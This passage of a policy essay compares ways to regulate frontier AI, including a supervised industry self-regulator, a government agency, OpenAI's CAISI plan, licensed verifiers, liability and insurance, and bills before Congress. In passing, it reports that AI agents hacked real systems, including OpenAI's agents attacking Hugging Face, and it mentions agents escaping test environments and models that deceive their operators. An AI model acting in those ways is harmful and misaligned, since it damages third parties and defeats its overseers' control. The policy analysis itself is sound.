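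The hearing takes place in September. FINRA can put people from other member firms on its hearing panels, but at an AI body those panelists would all work for Alder's rivals, so a professional hearing officer and two outside experts decide the case. They order Alder to pay the $60 million and accept the monitoring. Alder appeals to the board, where only the independent governors vote, and loses in December. The supervisor then cuts the extra penalty to $10 million because the body had started some tests late. Alder challenges the remaining $50 million in federal court, which upholds it a year later.

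By that time Alder has probably replaced the model. The appeals determine how much Alder pays, but the March suspension did more to remove the advantage of releasing early. Without the suspension, Alder would have had 13 extra days of sales, worth $130 million.

The case goes differently if the body is voluntary and has no supervisor, as SAFA's founders plan. Its staff ask Alder to withdraw the model, and Alder declines. The body can publish its findings, expel Alder, or sue it if Alder had promised in a contract to wait. A lawsuit would take months, and expulsion would free Alder from future reviews. The model stays on sale without a filter, and Alder's rivals have less reason to wait for their own reviews. If the rivals punished Alder together, for example by refusing to sell it computing power, they could face an antitrust case.

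Publicity would be the body's most effective enforcement tool. A bank or hospital might drop a model after reading that it had failed a safety test, so a developer with cautious business customers might well comply. A developer that sold mainly to individuals would be under less pressure to do so. Compulsory membership alone would not solve this problem, because a body without a supervisor probably could not lawfully block a release.

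### Could the body exclude a major developer?

FINRA can expel a small broker because the broker's customers have thousands of others to choose from. An AI body might have only a dozen members, and some would supply the armed forces, hospitals and much of the software industry. Suddenly expelling one of them could do more damage than its violation did. The developer would know this and might not believe a threat to expel it. The Justice Department faced a similar problem in 2005, when the audit firm KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters. It let KPMG pay $456 million instead of prosecuting it, partly for fear of leaving only three firms to audit most large companies.

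On the other hand, the government did take Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, and Axios reports that OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, hoping to avoid the same action. So the threat worked on a company that the government had not yet acted against. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few customers can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would be much harder.

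The supervisor can therefore credibly threaten to exclude a new model temporarily, but not to exclude a large developer permanently. It could make permanent exclusion a more credible threat by imposing it in steps, first barring the developer from releasing anything new while existing customers keep the models they already use, and then giving those customers 90 days to switch. It could also bar the executives responsible, a penalty FINRA relies on far more than expulsion.

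A developer that the body excludes should also always remain under its jurisdiction. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, but an AI developer barred from selling its models in the United States could still train them, use them internally and sell them abroad. It would have to remain open to inspection for as long as it did any of these things.

### An industry-wide slowdown

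Hassabis suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown, but he does not say what would trigger it, who would order it or how anyone would check that developers had complied.

Congress could set a trigger in advance, such as serious incidents of the same kind at two or more developers within six months. The summer of 2026 would have met that test, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked real systems. A fixed trigger would be harder to manipulate for political reasons, but developers might hide incidents if reporting one could stop the whole industry. A fixed trigger would also miss unforeseen dangers, so the law could also let two thirds of the independent governors recommend a slowdown on other evidence. Industry governors should not vote on this, since a pause would help a developer that had fallen behind and hurt the leader.

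The supervisor should issue the order, since an agreement among the developers would risk an antitrust case. The order should give public reasons, state what the developers must show before they can resume, and lapse after 60 days unless the supervisor renews it. A weakness of this arrangement is that a president who opposed any slowdown could still have the supervisor refuse to issue the order. Letting the private body issue it would avoid that veto, but would probably be unlawful.

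A slowdown does not have to stop all work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy and held back its largest planned training run. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards. The company says the slowdown caused significant costs and delays, and competitors had no obligation to wait. A regulator could order all developers to follow the same limits.

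Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. At the rate assumed earlier for each chip, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOPs in about 29 days. An inspector who read the data centre's usage records monthly might find a run only after it had finished, but weekly readings would reveal it by the time it was about a quarter done. The developer could try to pass the training off as work for customers or divide it among several data centres, so inspectors would also need its internal schedules, its cloud bills and statements from its safety officers.

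Other kinds of progress would be harder to detect. Researchers could keep looking for more efficient training methods, which need few chips to develop and would speed up every run after the pause. A US order also would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July. If Chinese developers kept working during a two-month slowdown, American developers would lose about 30% to 50% of that lead.

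## Choosing between a self-regulator and other designs

Congress could give most of the powers described so far to a government agency, to competing private auditors or to the courts. In April, Thomas argued that a supervised SRO would use them better. His argument has five premises:

1. Competition pushes developers to cut back on safety.
2. Developers know much more about their models than officials do.
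3. AI changes faster than Congress can legislate.
4. Some of the harm would be irreversible, and too large for anyone to compensate.
5. A supervised SRO deals with all of this better than the alternatives.

### How well the premises hold up

As evidence of the effects of competition, Thomas cites OpenAI's shortened testing and Anthropic's decision to give up a safety guarantee for new releases. Anthropic explained that one company's commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The best counter-argument is that safety also helps developers win customers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects developers to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to regulated industries. But a hospital can judge whether a model makes mistakes with the hospital's records much more easily than whether the model would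 help a stranger build a weapon. Competition may therefore make models more reliable in ordinary use while still weakening the precautions Thomas cares about.

Thomas points out that officials can't see a company's training data, methods or internal tests, and that government salaries put off the people who could interpret them. But the government also has knowledge that developers lack, such as the classified intelligence and the expertise in defending against cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that OpenAI lists. Ball opposes a central regulator but concedes that the American and British AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired able people. Thomas could answer that able testers still need the company's records, but a legal right to inspect them would help an agency's staff as much as a self-regulator's. Engineers on loan from a company may not know about its worst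 problems either. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Frontier AI changes quickly. Reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run, appeared in 2024. Ball notes that many earlier compute thresholds would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Congress can leave the details to an agency, but *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute and that companies have more ways to fight its rules. An SRO might draft rules faster than an agency, but a supervisor would have to approve them, and companies could challenge those approvals in court in much the same way.

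Thomas acknowledges that his premise about irreversible harm depends on believing the companies' own warnings. A sceptic would say that early rules impose definite burdens to prevent harms that may never come. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes having held a similar view. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that any law would probably miss the real risks because nobody knew what form they would take, and Anthropic supported only disclosure laws. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview showed how good a model could be at finding software flaws. That is strong evidence about hacking and weaker evidence about pathogens. Still, delaying a safe model by a month would do less lasting harm than releasing a pathogen, which nobody can recall.

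Competition and irreversible harm are both reasons for compulsory rules before release, but an agency could write those rules and end the race as well as an SRO could. Thomas's case for an SRO in particular therefore rests on expertise and speed, and the speed depends on how much the supervisor has to approve. The Cato Institute expects a body with power over billion-dollar releases to attract close supervision. The SRO might then be faster than an agency only at small changes, such as new test questions.

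### An agency on the pattern of aviation

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would require models above a compute threshold to undergo independent testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

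Limiting the agency to four risks answers one of Ball's main objections. He fears that a central regulator would give doctors, lawyers and media companies a single place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs, such as requiring a licensed professional to review a model's work. They would have little reason to lobby an agency that could test only for risks such as pathogens and hacking.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a power to block releases would protect incumbents. It compares Amodei's plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. The comparison fits a self-regulator better than it fits his plan, because a self-regulator's incumbent members would vote on the rules.

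An agency can still depend on the industry for expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration lets authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, and Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency then grounded the model for 20 months, which no voluntary body could have done.

Amodei would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects, so his plan is closer to Thomas's than the aviation comparison suggests. The main difference is that Amodei's plan would give developers no seats on the body that makes the rules.

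### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not stop a launch. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide how to proceed. OpenAI also wants private assessors certified by CAISI to periodically examine how developers monitor powerful models used internally and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

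The one real advantage of having no veto is that mistakes do less harm. In the earlier example, a review wrongly held back 1.8 safe models a year. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer of a safe model could explain why the finding was wrong and launch on time, but the developer of a dangerous model could also dispute the finding and launch.

OpenAI's deadline is a more serious weakness. If CAISI fails to finish on time, even for lack of staff or chips, the developer may release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore end pre-release testing by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the requirement. It would be safer to refer an unfinished case to a senior official, who could grant a short extension or allow the release.

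SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI wants a civilian body in charge, while that week's executive order gave the main role to the National Security Agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the plan lopsided because it specifies how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how CAISI would measure danger or set thresholds. In September, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

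### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would license several private regulators, and each company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and Hadfield and Clark hoped they would invent better ways to monitor AI, including ways that use AI.

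Ball adapted the idea into a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued when a customer misused its model to harm someone, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have faced a claim over the Hugging Face attack.

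Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Ball's remedy is for the commission to revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer it had certified. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $15 million a year, and losing that protection would cost it $300 million. Choosing the lenient verifier would then save money on average unless the chance of revocation exceeded 5% a year. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that had certified most of the industry, much as prosecutors hesitated to destroy KPMG.

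Thomas objects that the penalty would be weaker in the small, specialised bodies that Ball also wants, because a body with two members has little peer pressure. He also thinks regulatory markets would duplicate work, since the government would have to run its own tests to check the private regulators' results. Some duplication is worthwhile, however, because a second test is the best way to find out whether the first one missed something.

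Ball would consider capping the shield, for example at $500 million of property damage. The cap matters for catastrophic risks because a full shield would leave victims of the worst misuse with no claim against the developer. OpenAI's paper opposes such "blanket safe harbors".

California enacted a version of this model on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and, from 2029, bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their judgement. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI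 Auditors*. His order also raises the possibility of stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and developing an AI "kill switch".

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". But the new laws do not require an audit to do business in California. They offer an incentive, since an audit can help a company defend itself against claims of AI harm. Thomas's criticism of the bill in April, that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a competitor from skipping it, therefore still applies to the law.

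Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped pass in 2026, as a transparency law. OpenAI names it, along with the California and New York frontier laws, as a foundation for a federal statute under which large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company complied with the law and with its own safety framework. If that framework is weak, these audits would have the same gap as Google's.

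### Liability and insurance

Tort law, which lets people sue for injury or loss, almost certainly applies to some harms from AI already, so the United States will rely on it if Congress does nothing. It lets courts respond to harms that have happened, and no company can capture every judge and jury. Ball's objections are largely practical. Jurors with no knowledge of AI would help set the first standards, and plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

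Thomas's objection is stronger for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would save money by not spending $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent twice that much expected damage.

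Some scholars would correct this by imposing punitive damages for near misses. The Hugging Face attack would be a good candidate for such damages. But Thomas points out that someone would first have to define a near miss, and that the definition would soon be out of date.

Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. According to Thomas, private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of $500 million, or 0.05% of the damage in the example. Above that, federal law makes all reactor operators share the cost of an accident, up to a total of more than $15 billion. If AI developers had to share the cost of one another's disasters, each would have a reason to watch the rest. Thomas thinks they would do so through private bargains and end up with an SRO without public oversight.

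Insurers would also need to know which precautions work. Thomas writes that cyber insurers took decades to make their customers safer, and eventually did so by requiring well-known measures such as prompt software updates. Nobody yet has a comparable set of measures for models that deceive their operators.

### Plans in Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to give them the access they need. Before a release, independent auditors would verify that the developer had met the standards.

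The framework has no industry board and resembles Amodei's plan more than Thomas's, although MeriTalk does not say who could stop a release. The institute is an odd choice to write binding rules because it is not a regulator. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, and MeriTalk noted before the midterm elections that she could return as chair if Democrats won back the Senate.

Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act is harder to classify because she is rewriting it. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines deployment as making a model available to someone else, unless this is mainly for evaluation. Duties that begin at deployment would therefore not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Another House draft, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier model developers to obtain a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking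 the Great American AI Act*.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Speed of rule changes | Access to expertise | Protection against capture | Power to stop a release | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | Minor changes at once, others in months | Industry pay and engineers on loan | Independent majority and a supervisor | Yes, under the supervisor's control | Federal statute |
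| Amodei's agency | Often slow, unless Congress allows shortcuts | Own staff or authorised private testers | No industry votes, but the president controls the agency | Yes, for four risks | Federal statute |
| OpenAI's CAISI | Fast for test methods | Existing testers and classified data | Less reason to capture it, but Congress controls its budget | No | Federal statute |
| Ball's verifiers | Fast, as each writes its own standards | Private experts | Threat of losing the licence, but developers choose their verifier | No, but can withdraw the liability shield | State or federal statute |
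| California's auditors | Depends on the state laws they audit | Private experts | Conflict-of-interest rules | No | In place, with some duties starting later |
| Liability and insurance | Slow, through individual cases | Expert witnesses and insurers | Many separate courts | Rarely before harm occurs | None for ordinary claims; a statute for compulsory insurance |
| Cantwell's framework | Unclear | Government and independent experts | Independent audits | Unclear | Federal statute |

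### Could an agency have the same advantages?

In July, Thomas conceded that Congress could, in theory, give an agency everything he likes about an SRO. It could let the agency pay market salaries, fund it from industry, exempt it from the usual rulemaking delays and put industry experts on its committees. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator these features and has repeatedly given them to SROs.

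He is right about the full combination of features, but Congress has given public bodies most of them separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export-control rules from the usual requirement for public notice and comment. Most scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories work for contractors, outside civil-service pay scales. The PCAOB, with its levy and high salaries, comes closest to having the full combination.

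Thomas has better evidence about what Congress usually does than about what it can do. Ball gives the example of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which has had bipartisan support for restricting advanced chips but not enough money or modern computers to enforce the restrictions. An AI agency that relied on annual budgets could easily be underfunded too. But Thomas's SRO also needs an unusual statute, with a levy, an antitrust exception and a new supervisor. A Congress willing to pass that statute might also be willing to fund an agency properly.

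The two advantages of an SRO that a government agency would find hardest to copy are salaries of $1 million and a board that the president cannot dismiss. An agency could work around its lower salaries by hiring private testers under contract, as Amodei's plan would allow, but after *Slaughter* it could not protect its board from dismissal. An SRO is therefore worth its extra constitutional risk mainly if political interference with the tests is a greater danger than industry influence over them.

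### Would an industry body displace stronger law?

Creating an industry body could directly displace stronger law if Congress cancelled state rules at the same time. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic would accept this only as part of a "rigorous" federal law. The companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws partly for that reason. But if Congress cancelled state frontier laws on 1 January 2027 and the new body took two years to write its first binding test, developers would have neither state nor federal safety rules until 2029. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state rule in force until a federal rule on the same subject takes effect.

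A self-regulator can also displace legislation by weakening the political pressure for it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts Newsom's new laws with a September White House meeting where AI executives endorsed self-regulation. If SAFA starts work and nothing terrible happens, legislators may decide they need not act. The electricity industry's history gives some support to this fear, since its voluntary council ran for nearly forty years before Congress acted.

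The same history also supports those who would rather have a weak body now than none. When federal regulators approved the first mandatory electricity standards in 2007, they chose 83 from more than 100 that the industry's council had already prepared. A voluntary AI body could likewise develop tests and train people to run them while Congress debates. Public pressure would probably continue, since 80% of American adults in a poll cited by Thomas wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed.

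A weak body is better than none if it leaves state laws in place and publishes enough for outsiders to see when a developer ignores it. It could easily be worse than none if it keeps its findings secret or if Congress preempts state laws in exchange for creating it. A fixed date for Congress to review the body would help, because supporters of a voluntary start could otherwise delay the mandatory stage for as long as the industry council did.

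### When each design is the better choice

A self-regulator makes the most sense if tests need constant revision, the best testers will not work for government pay, and Congress gives both the independent governors and the supervisor real power. It also needs enough members, because two developers could agree to enforce the rules leniently against each other, while among six, one will usually gain from strict enforcement against another.

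If Congress is willing to pay for expertise, an agency is the better choice for blocking dangerous models, because developers would have no vote and fewer grounds for a constitutional challenge. An agency would also suit a government that wanted other countries to accept its test results. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept the standards of an industry-funded American body. Amodei warns that even the agency he proposes may not be enough if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

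OpenAI's plan makes sense while the tests are still unreliable, or if Congress can agree on inspections but not on a veto. Once a test can reliably identify a model that helps people make biological weapons, it is hard to justify letting the company that wants to sell the model decide whether to release it.

Licensed verifiers are better suited to the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models. A hiring tool and a medical chatbot need different standards, and a verifier's mistake is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A state can also license verifiers without waiting for Congress.

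Liability works best for harm that is common, easy to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as losses from faulty code. It can be combined with any of the other designs, as long as Congress does not give developers blanket immunity in exchange for accepting that design.
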